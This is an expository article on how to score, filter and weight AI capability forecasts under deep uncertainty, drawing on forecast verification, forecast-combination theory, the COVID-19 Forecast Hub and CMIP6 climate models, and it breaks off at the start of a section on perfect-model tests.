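# Choosing which AI capability forecasts and evaluation models to rely on under deep uncertainty

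## What is being chosen, and how forecasts are scored

AI capability forecasts are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. They can be dates, probabilities, or curves extrapolated from past test results. They often disagree, but governments and AI developers still have to plan around them. A common way to handle the disagreement is to score the forecasts against past outcomes, then discard those that score badly or give them less weight.

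Suppose an official must decide when safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks have to be ready. A panel of experts gives 2033 as its median year for the relevant AI capability. Extending the trend in past test results gives 2028, and doing the same with a different measure of capability gives 2030. (The years are invented.) Building for 2028 may tie up money and staff for years before anyone needs the safeguards, but if 2028 turns out to be right, building for 2033 leaves five years of exposure. The official would naturally ask next which of these sources has been right before.

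The panel is a forecaster, meaning a person, group or AI system that states what it expects. Analysts can score the panel's past forecasts without knowing how it made them. The trend line is a forecasting model, an explicit rule that turns past data into a future value, and anyone can rerun it from an earlier date. The gap between 2028 and 2030 comes from the evaluation model, the statistical model that turns test results (which tasks a system solved and which it failed) into an estimate of capability. Analysts cannot observe capability directly, but they can check whether the estimate predicts test results they held back. Any error in the evaluation model carries into every forecast built on its output.

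The validation target is the observed quantity against which analysts score forecasts or models. The decision target is the quantity the decision depends on, which often nobody has observed yet. For the official, the validation target might be last year's benchmark results, while the decision target is the year an AI system becomes able to carry out a damaging attack on a defended network.

In weather forecasting, the event used to score a forecast, such as rain, is often the event people wanted to know about. Even so, WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide by meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, distinguishes a forecast's quality (how well it matches what happened) from its value (how much it helps somebody make a decision). A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. A model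 that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet it may be very useful to whoever writes the public forecast.

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

An insurer that prices car accidents faces ordinary risk. It can't predict who will crash, but it has a long record of similar cases, the causes of accidents change slowly, and rival actuaries would arrive at similar probabilities. The official has no comparable record, faces a process that changes quickly, and can't expect experts to agree on the probabilities.

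*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that relate the main driving forces to each other, the probability distributions for the key variables, and the value of different outcomes. The decision about cyber safeguards could involve all three. One analyst may think that AI progress follows spending on computing power, while another thinks it depends on research ideas. Two analysts who use the same model may still disagree about how likely spending is to fall. A finance ministry and a security agency may also differ in how they weigh a year of unneeded expense against a year of exposure.

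Under deep uncertainty, analysts can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, according to i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty*. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that predictions made under such conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Taken at full strength, his argument would make searching for the best forecast a mistake, and some decision methods do without one. But the official still has to put some year in the budget, and some forecasts may be bad enough to leave out. The uncertainty also varies with the question. Next month's score on an existing benchmark is fairly close to ordinary risk, while the year of the first serious AI-run attack is arguably far from it.

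### The skill metrics

A skill metric is a rule that gives a forecast a number for how well it matched the outcome. For forecasts that consist of single values, the usual choice is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). With forecasts $f_i$ and observations $o_i$,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2}.$$

The WMO guide gives an example of ten temperature forecasts with an average absolute error of 2.8 °C and an RMSE of 3.2 °C. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight. The worst day, with an error of 6 °C, contributes 36 of the 100 in the sum of squared errors. This weighting matters a good deal for quantities that grow exponentially. Suppose a capability measure is 60 in one year and 960 in a later year, and a forecaster predicts half the true value both times. The squared errors are 900 and 230,400, so the later year almost entirely determines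 the score. If the analyst takes logarithms first, the two misses count equally.

When a forecast is a probability $p$ for a yes-or-no event, the standard metric is the Brier score,

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the U.S. Weather Bureau to deal with forecasters who played the system. His complaint was that they often found it easier to work out what would score well than to work out the weather.

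Under the Brier score this kind of gaming does not pay. If a forecaster believes that the true probability is $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the stated forecast, and the first is smallest when $p=q$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast has the best expected score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, and its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

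Here is how three forecasts of the same event come out. The skill column, explained below, compares each with a baseline of 0.5.

| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Skill if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.7, the first scores better if the event happens. But one event is little evidence of whose probabilities are better. If the true chance was 0.7, the second forecaster was exactly right and still scored worse.

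Many capability forecasts cover a whole range of values or dates, and for these the usual metric is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome at or below $x$, and let $y$ be the actual outcome. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 where the outcome is at or below $x$, and 0 elsewhere. At each threshold $x$, the expression under the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at or below $x$?" The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. If a forecaster puts half the probability on 2027 and half on 2031, and the outcome is 2029, the forecast probability is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.25 at every threshold between 2027 and 2031. Over those four years, this adds up to a CRPS of 1 year. A forecaster who put all the probability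 on 2031 would get a CRPS of 2 years, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error.

None of these numbers means much without something to compare it with. A skill score supplies the comparison by setting the forecast's score $S$ against the score $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of a baseline, a simple forecast that a useful one should beat:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{S}{S_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

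A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his original version of the score, which adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. The forecasts' skill against that baseline is about 0.55.

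The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast appears skilful. In the table, the forecast of 0.7 has a skill of 0.64, but against a baseline of 0.8, which scores 0.04, its skill is −1.25. For AI capabilities, "no change" has been an easy baseline to beat and "the trend continues" is much harder, so a skill score without its baseline is close to useless. WMO also warns that the Brier skill score is unstable on small samples, especially for rare events, and that it is not strictly proper, so reporting the probability you believe no longer guarantees the best expected score.

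Averaging scores over mixed questions can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin flips averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is the better score. The first forecaster may well be more useful to an official who worries about a rare and very damaging event.

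Different proper scoring rules can also rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities in simulated strategy games, such as the size of a treasury. They compared accuracy with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On CRPS at the longest horizon, the more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.42, but on the Brier score they did better, at +0.45. The CRPS correlation is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02), but the sign also flipped when the researchers computed Brier scores from the same forecasts. The more capable models had raised their upper estimates in line with growth trends that later broke. A Brier score at one threshold misses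 most of that error because it does not measure how far the estimates were above the outcome.

The official's choice of metric should therefore depend on how the loss arises. CRPS is the closer match if harm grows with each year of delay, while a Brier score at the deadline is closer if the loss depends entirely on one deadline.

### Testing a method on the past

In-sample fit measures how closely a model matches the data used to set its parameters. It favours flexible models. A curve with as many free parameters as data points can pass through every point and still be very wrong a year later.

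To guard against this, the analyst fits the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest, called the holdout. For an evaluation model, a random tenth of the test results may be enough, because the task is to fill in missing results. A random holdout is too easy for a forecasting model, because if the fitted data include 2023 and 2025, the model only has to interpolate to "predict" 2024.

In a backtest, the analyst fits a method to data up to a past date and scores it on later data. Expanding-window cross-validation repeats this from successive dates. Packt's *Performing forward-chaining cross-validation* describes a version in which the analyst divides the record into consecutive blocks, trains on the first five and tests on the sixth, then retrains on the first six and tests on the seventh, and so on to the end. For AI capabilities, this might mean fitting a trend to models released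 through 2022 and scoring it on those released in 2023, then fitting through 2023 and scoring on 2024.

Backtests can leak information about the outcomes being forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled before 2026. They judged that, for reasons of this kind, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and at least 10% in another needed little or no forecasting. Backtests of trend lines have a similar problem, because an analyst who picks the shape of a curve in 2026 and backtests it from 2022 already knows roughly how those four years went, even if the later data are withheld from the fit. Collecting forecasts on open questions and waiting for the answers avoids these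 leaks, but it can take months or years.

The harder problem is that AI models supply few independent tests. A dozen new models look like a dozen chances to catch a forecast out. But developers build each model on the data and methods of the one before, and competitors take up the same techniques. If a new training method speeds everyone up, a trend line from before the change will come out too low for all the later models together, and the analyst has really seen one miss. There is a simple formula for the loss of information. If $n$ errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as informative as the average of

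$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With twelve models and a correlation of 0.5 (a value picked for illustration), that is about 1.8. With a thousand models it is still just under 2.

Expanding windows do not solve this problem, because the same break in the trend falls inside several of them. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with question sets, where a forecaster whose answers all assume the same election result has a fair chance of an excellent score, and when many forecasters compete, the top scorer has probably been lucky. They recommend several separate test periods, each with its own starting date. A six-year record of AI capabilities has room for two such periods if the forecasts look three years ahead.

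### From past scores to a future decision

Each of these procedures scores forecasts against past outcomes, so an official who uses the scores to make a decision about the future must assume that whatever made a forecast accurate on the validation target will also make it accurate on the decision target. Sometimes there is good reason to believe this. If a model's forecasts for the last three years were wrong because it left out spending on computing power, and that spending will also drive AI capabilities over the next three, its bad score is a reason to distrust its next forecast.

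The assumption is weakest where a regime change (a shift in the process that generates the data) is possible. Lempert and colleagues warn that factors very different from today's drivers, and hard to imagine from today's experience, may dominate the long-term future. For example, two forecasting models in October 2026 might make identical predictions up to 2028. In the first, capability doubles every six months indefinitely and crosses the official's danger line in 2030. In the second, growth stops short of the line after 2028. The models have the same RMSE, CRPS and skill in every backtest that anyone can run today, but the official needs the safeguards only if the first is right, in which case they must be ready by 2030. To separate the models before 2028, the official would need evidence about what might stop the growth, which past scores don't contain.

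## Ways to discard or down-weight weak forecasts

An ensemble is a set of forecasts used together, and each forecast in it is a member. The official's ensemble has three members, the expert panel and the two trend lines. The official can filter them by discarding the low scorers, or weight them by keeping them all but giving the better ones more influence. Filtering gives some members a weight of zero, so much of the same arithmetic applies to both.

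### Pass marks, short lists and medians

The simplest filter keeps a forecast if it beats a baseline, but the result can depend on which baseline is used. Economists disagreed for years about whether the Phillips curve, which forecasts inflation from unemployment, was useful. Stock and Watson found in 1999 that it beat a forecast of no change, and Atkeson and Ohanian found in 2001 that it did not. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, traced the dispute to two versions of "no change". On US consumer prices from 1984 to 1996, the Phillips curve had an RMSE of 1.39, compared with 2.14 for repeating last month's inflation rate and 1.21 for repeating the past year's. Its skill was therefore 0.35 against the monthly baseline and −0.15 against the yearly one.

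Another common filter ranks the members by past accuracy and keeps the top $k$. Following only the top forecaster ($k=1$) is risky. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year he ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation.

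Mannes and colleagues propose instead taking a plain average of the forecasts from the top three to six forecasters. The analyst then has to identify only some of the better forecasters, and errors in opposite directions still partly cancel. People tend to underrate how much errors cancel. Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and asked 96 adults how far off the average of all five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven answered 30, which is right only if all five always miss on the same side. In laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people and about 28,000 forecasts by economists, these small groups consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the whole panel.

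Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, compared several ways of choosing a small group of forecasters from surveys of professional forecasters in the US and the euro zone. When they ranked forecasters on the previous four quarters, the group's mean squared error was on average 16% below the full panel's, and it was lower in 87% of 30 trials. When they ranked forecasters on the full record, the group's error was on average 1% above the panel's. Their best method, which cut the error by 26%, started with the full panel and removed forecasters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced the group's past error. The 26% figure probably overstates the improvement, because they chose a one-quarter training period after seeing that it worked best, and the trials share many of the same forecasters and years.

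The usefulness of a rule to keep the best five also depends on the size of the pool. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll explains that he and his co-authors had pools of 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people in mind. The rule is of little use to an official with only three sources.

Trimming doesn't require a track record. The analyst sorts the current forecasts, drops the most extreme ones at each end and averages the rest. Suppose five forecasters name 2028, 2030, 2031, 2033 and 2090. The mean is 2042, later than four of the five. Dropping the earliest and latest gives a mean of 2031. The median, which trims everything but the middle forecast, is also 2031. The danger is that an extreme forecast may be right. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that when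 infections grew exponentially, sometimes only one or two models predicted it. A screen for outliers could easily have removed those models.

### When a weaker forecast still helps

Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts in 1969, in a paper that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) calls the seminal work on the subject. Suppose that the two forecasts have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ that average zero, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second gets $1-w$, the combined error is $we_1+(1-w)e_2$, and its variance is

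$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the combined variance is $0.36\times1+0.16\times1.5=0.60$. Equal weights give 0.625, and the better forecast alone gives 1.0. In this case, a pass mark that removed the weaker forecast would increase the variance far more than weighting the two equally.

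With a correlation of 0.9, the two forecasts mostly make the same mistakes, so there is little left to cancel. Equal weights now give about 1.18, and the official would do better to drop the weaker forecast. The switch comes where equal weights do exactly as well as the better forecast alone. Setting $V(1/2)=\sigma_1^2$ gives

$$\rho=\frac{3\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}=\frac{1.5}{2\sqrt{1.5}}\approx0.61.$$

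| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Variance, best weights | Variance, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Variance, equal weights | Variance, better forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the best weight on the weaker forecast is −0.35. In theory, the official should subtract part of that forecast, because it shows which way the better one is likely to be wrong. But this gains about 4% over dropping the weaker forecast, and it is risky to act on a negative weight estimated from a short record.

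A weak forecast's value in a combination depends on whether its errors differ from those of the other forecasts. Two trend lines fitted to the same benchmark results both inherit any fault in those results. An expert panel with a worse record than either line may still deserve a place if it errs for different reasons. Scoring each forecast separately doesn't show whether their errors are shared. Differences between forecasts also matter when each forecast is a full probability distribution. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for a broad family of scoring rules, if all the forecasts have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximize their expected disagreement.

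All this assumes that the forecasts' errors average out to zero. If every forecast dates the capability two years too late, the combined forecast will be two years too late whatever the weights.

### Weights from past performance

Inverse-error weighting gives each member a weight proportional to one over its past mean squared error, scaled so the weights add up to 1. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which is the best choice if the errors are uncorrelated. But the method ignores correlation. When the correlation is 0.9, these weights give a variance of 1.13, so the official would again do better using the more accurate forecast alone.

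Bayesian model averaging starts from a prior probability for each model and updates it by how well the model predicted the data. For model $M_k$ and observations $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$P(M_k\mid y)\propto P(M_k)\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},M_k).$$

The resulting probabilities become the weights. Minus the logarithm of the product is the model's total logarithmic score, so this method also rewards good past scores, but very steeply. Suppose that model A is always 1 unit too high and model B is always 1.2 units too low, and both state a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.25. After 50 observations the odds are about 60,000 to 1, so the weighted average is practically the same as A's forecast and is still 1 unit too high.

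Stacking instead picks the weights that minimize the combined forecast's error on data held back from fitting. Here it would put 6/11 on A and 5/11 on B, and the errors would cancel exactly. The two methods differ because the Bayesian weights are probabilities that each model is the true one, assuming that one of them is. Under deep uncertainty that assumption is hard to accept, and the parties may also disagree on the priors.

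Stacking can take advantage of errors that offset each other, but it requires more estimation. Ray and colleagues tried stacking weights chosen to optimise the ensemble's own score over a training period. The best versions did about as well as simpler weights based on each member's score, but their results depended more on the number of members and the length of the training period.

### The forecast combination puzzle

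A plain average of forecasts often does at least as well as a weighted one, although well-chosen weights should in theory do better. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Olsson and Loveday's results include a small example, in which they combined only the economists who had improved the panel's forecast. Weighting these economists equally gave an error 11% below the full panel's. Weighting them by how much each had contributed gave an error only 4% below, and the results varied more than three times as much from trial to trial.

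Much of the explanation is noise. Claeskens and co-authors argued in 2016 that the usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, when in reality somebody has to estimate them from a limited record. The example above shows what this costs. Rewriting the variance around the best weight gives

$$V(w)=V(w^*)+(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2)(w-w^*)^2.$$

If the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the combined forecast's error is $0.60+2.5(w-0.6)^2$, where $w$ is the weight on the more accurate forecast. Equal weights miss the best weight by 0.1, which adds 0.025 to the variance. Error in an estimated weight adds variance in the same way. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a weight estimated from $n$ independent past outcomes has a standard error of about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 24 outcomes to match equal weights. With 12 outcomes,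 estimated weights give an average variance of about 0.65, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. With 100 outcomes, they give about 0.606, a 3% improvement over equal weights.

Estimating weights adds more error when there are more members. If the weights of $M$ members are freely estimated from $n$ past outcomes, the variance rises above its best value by a fraction of roughly $(M-1)/n$, which is about 25% for ten members and 36 outcomes. AI forecasts rarely have close to 36 independent outcomes behind them, because successive AI models have so much in common.

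Estimation error only partly explains why estimated weights often fail to beat equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, reports Elliott's finding that even the largest possible gain from ideal weights is often small. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that many candidate forecasts contain little information about the outcome, which brings the ideal weights close to equal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of accuracy can't distinguish estimated from equal weights when both combine the same models, because noise in the models themselves hides the difference. If so, many of the reported cases where estimated weights did worse may not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

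Other methods can beat the plain average, though. Olsson and Loveday cite a study of euro-zone forecasters in which the plain average beat many other combinations on growth and unemployment but not on inflation, and no method was best throughout. An analyst who has a long, stable record to work from and forecasts that clearly differ in quality may well gain from weighting them.

### Testing whether one member is really better

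The same noise affects filters. Before discarding a member, the official should check whether its bad score could be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test does this for two forecasts. Let $d_t$ be the loss of one forecast on occasion $t$ minus the loss of the other. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error,

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}(\bar d)}}.$$

Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is worse than another's by an average of 0.05 over 12 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The $t$-statistic is then about 1.15, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. It would take about 35 independent questions for the same gap to be significant. When forecasts overlap in time, the differences are usually correlated, so the analyst needs to allow for a larger standard error.

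Twenty members form 190 pairs, and testing every pair would produce several "significant" differences by chance. The model confidence set of Hansen and colleagues avoids this. It first tests whether all members have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the member with the largest excess loss over the group average, measured in standard errors, and repeats the test on the rest. The procedure stops when a test fails to reject equality. With enough data, the remaining members include the best one with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%.

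Hansen and colleagues illustrate the stopping rule with a sequence of tests whose p-values begin 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04. At the 5% level, the analyst removes four members and stops at the fifth test. The sixth p-value, 0.04, doesn't count because the procedure has already stopped.

The size of the surviving set shows how much the data can settle. Hansen and colleagues compared 25 equations for the US central bank's interest rate on 112 quarters of data, and by one measure of fit 13 of them survived at the 90% level. They also applied the method to inflation forecasts, but Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) later disclosed that a programming error had put a different test statistic into that analysis, so its lists of survivors are less reliable. (The error doesn't affect the RMSEs for the Phillips curve.)

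Surviving elimination is only weak evidence that a member is good, because the record may be too short to expose a bad one. The method also can't assess forecasts that nobody entered. Finally, it works best on near-copies, which by the Bates and Granger result are the members an ensemble can most easily spare. If two members' losses each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$, the difference between them has a variance of $2(1-r)$. At a correlation of 0.9 this is a tenth of its value at zero, so it takes much less data to find the worse of the two. Members with independent errors are harder to rank, and dropping one by mistake does more harm to the ensemble.

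The guarantee also requires the expected difference in loss between any two members to stay constant over time. If the best forecaster in one period becomes the worst in the next, the test has no fixed ranking to detect.

### COVID-19 forecasts, where the target stayed the same

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub shows how weighting performs when forecasts are validated on the same quantity that decisions depend on. From 2020, research groups sent the Hub weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. The Hub combined them, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the result in its official communications. Anyone who weighted the groups by their forecasts of last month's cases would use those weights to forecast next month's cases.

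Ray and colleagues compared untrained ensembles, which gave every member equal weight, with trained ones, which used past scores. Their metric was the weighted interval score, an approximation to the CRPS for forecasts given as a list of quantiles. They expressed each member's score $r_m$ relative to a baseline that carried the latest weekly count forward with growing uncertainty, so that a value below 1 beat the baseline. The trained ensembles kept the ten members with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each the weight

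$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}.$$

When $\theta$ is 0 the weights are equal, and as it grows, the member with the best score gets more of the weight. With $\theta=5$, two members scoring 0.8 and 1.0 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Each week the researchers reset $\theta$ to the value that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. They used only the counts available at the time, because later revisions could change which members looked best.

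During development, up to the end of April 2021, the trained ensembles did better than the untrained ones on both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing their methods and ran them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. The trained ensembles again did better on deaths, and the trained median beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. But on cases, their average scores were much worse than the equal-weight median's, by about 2,000 weekly cases per state for the trained mean and 2,400 for the trained median.

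Weighting models by past scores caused problems when trends changed direction, because the trained ensemble gave two models more weight just as their forecasts got worse. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score, so its weight rose. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which predicted the rise of the Omicron wave but overshot near the peak.

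Ray and colleagues attribute the difference between cases and deaths to the information available. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a good model of deaths can predict a turn, and a few ensemble members forecast deaths well throughout. Cases have no comparably reliable early signal. The members with the best records on cases had often extrapolated the recent trend, which works until the trend changes, and training made the ensemble overshoot more at the peaks. Extrapolating a trend in AI capabilities can likewise produce an excellent record during years of steady growth.

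When the researchers retrospectively capped each member's weight at 20% or 30% of the total, the trained forecasts of cases improved considerably, mostly in short periods near the peaks. They chose that test after seeing the problem, so it is weaker evidence than the forward-looking comparison. The Hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021 and a 30% cap in January 2022.

The trained ensembles' success on deaths didn't carry over to Europe, where they did worse than the equal-weight median on both targets. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so a list of the ten best could leave some countries with very few forecasts. The most consistent result was that the median did better than the mean among equal-weight ensembles. A single extreme forecast can shift the mean a lot, and teams occasionally submitted one because of a software error or a spike in the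 reported data.

### Performance weights on AI questions

In an older comparison, staff at the forecasting site Metaculus scored two kinds of combined forecast on all the site's resolved questions about AI. The Community Prediction was a median of users' forecasts that took account of when they made them. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with better records, then pushed the result towards the extremes to correct for excess caution.

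| | Community median | Performance-weighted | Uninformed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| CRPS (rescaled), 88 questions about quantities or dates | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast was 12% better on the yes-or-no questions and 7% worse on the others. It combined weighting with the push to extremes, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. But a staff member found that the community median was already overconfident on the questions about quantities and dates where it did worst, and that pushing it further made this worse. The samples are also small. In the site's own simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

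The questions covered funding, legislation and company strategy as well as AI capabilities, and Metaculus cautioned that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. An official who used that record to weight forecasts of cyber capabilities would have been relying partly on how accurately forecasters had predicted export bans.

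## Climate models that warm too fast

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub could weight forecasts of cases by each group's past accuracy on cases. Climate planners often can't weight models by their past accuracy on the quantity they need. A water utility sizing a reservoir for the 2070s needs to know how rainfall will change in its own catchment, but scientists commonly judge climate models by how well they reproduce the rise in global temperature. The validation target therefore differs from the decision target, and climate scientists have tested whether weighting models by their fit to global temperature also improves their rainfall projections.

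### One model, one vote

Every six or seven years, the main climate modelling centres run their models on the same assumed greenhouse-gas concentrations and submit the results to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used to average the models' results with equal weights, a practice climate scientists call model democracy.

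Climate scientists gave the models equal weight, although nobody thought the models were equally good. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest post by climate researchers, critics attacked this practice for years without finding a better alternative that worked in general. Equal weights also gave sensible answers, because the models' spread roughly matched what other evidence suggested.

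The match no longer held in the sixth round, CMIP6, for how strongly the models respond to carbon dioxide. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard measures of this response. The transient climate response (TCR) is the global warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled at a rise of 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. The equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles and then stays at that level.

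Of the CMIP6 models, 18% had an ECS above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round, CMIP5. In a 2020 review, Sherwood and co-authors combined temperature records, evidence from ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and estimated a 90% probability that the ECS is between 2.2 and 4.9 °C. Other studies found that the very sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

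Hausfather and colleagues explain that the CMIP6 models represent ice, water and clouds in a more sophisticated way than their predecessors, and that a single improvement can change a model's sensitivity in ways that are often impossible to predict. So a "hot model" may represent clouds better than the previous version even though it warms too fast.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) stopped treating the models equally for global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by their agreement with observed warming. It then combined that average with the output of an emulator, a much simpler climate model, tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The result, which the IPCC called "assessed warming", was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower in 2100 than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. Measured from 2015–2020,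 that is 15% to 29% less warming.

But the IPCC published assessed projections only for global average temperature and sea level. Anyone who needed projections of local rainfall or the number of very hot days still had to use the full set of models, including the hot ones.

### Screening and warming levels

Hausfather and colleagues proposed that these users keep only models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the range that the IPCC judged in AR6 to have a 66% chance of containing the true value. The average of the remaining models closely matches the IPCC's assessed warming, and because they are full climate models, they also provide regional temperatures, rainfall and daily extremes. This filter removes about 40% of the ensemble. Filtering on ECS instead, with limits of 2.5 and 4 °C, works about as well for global temperature but removes 60%.

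The researchers acknowledge that removing a model because it warms too fast also removes its information about everything else. Their example is future drought in south-western North America. Projections vary widely, but the differences have little to do with the models' sensitivity, so filtering on sensitivity drops many models without clearly improving accuracy.

Their alternative is to report impacts by warming level, which AR6 also did extensively. Suppose a hot model reaches 2 °C of warming in 2040 and a cooler one reaches it in 2060 (invented dates). The analyst compares each model's rainfall around the year it reaches 2 °C, rather than comparing both in 2050. Both models then describe a world 2 °C warmer, and the analyst can keep the whole ensemble.

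A 2021 study by McCrystall and co-authors shows how much this matters. It made news with the claim that rain would replace snow as the main form of Arctic precipitation decades earlier than scientists had thought. The claim came from comparing the plain averages of CMIP6 and CMIP5 by calendar year. In *Making predictions with the CMIP6 ensemble*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2021) attributed most of the difference to the hot models, which reach any given temperature sooner. The study also compared the two generations at equal levels of warming and found a much smaller difference.

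To work out when its reservoir must be ready, the water utility has to combine warming levels with a separate estimate of when the world will reach each one, such as the IPCC's assessed warming. Using warming levels also means assuming that a world at 2 °C looks much the same however quickly it got there. According to Carbon Brief, this holds for most climate variables, but the speed of warming and the pattern of aerosol pollution matter in some cases.

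### Testing weights on a simulated future

The utility can't wait until the 2070s to find out whether a filter worked. The imperfect-model test, also called the perfect-model or model-as-truth test, avoids the wait by using a simulated future in place of the real one.

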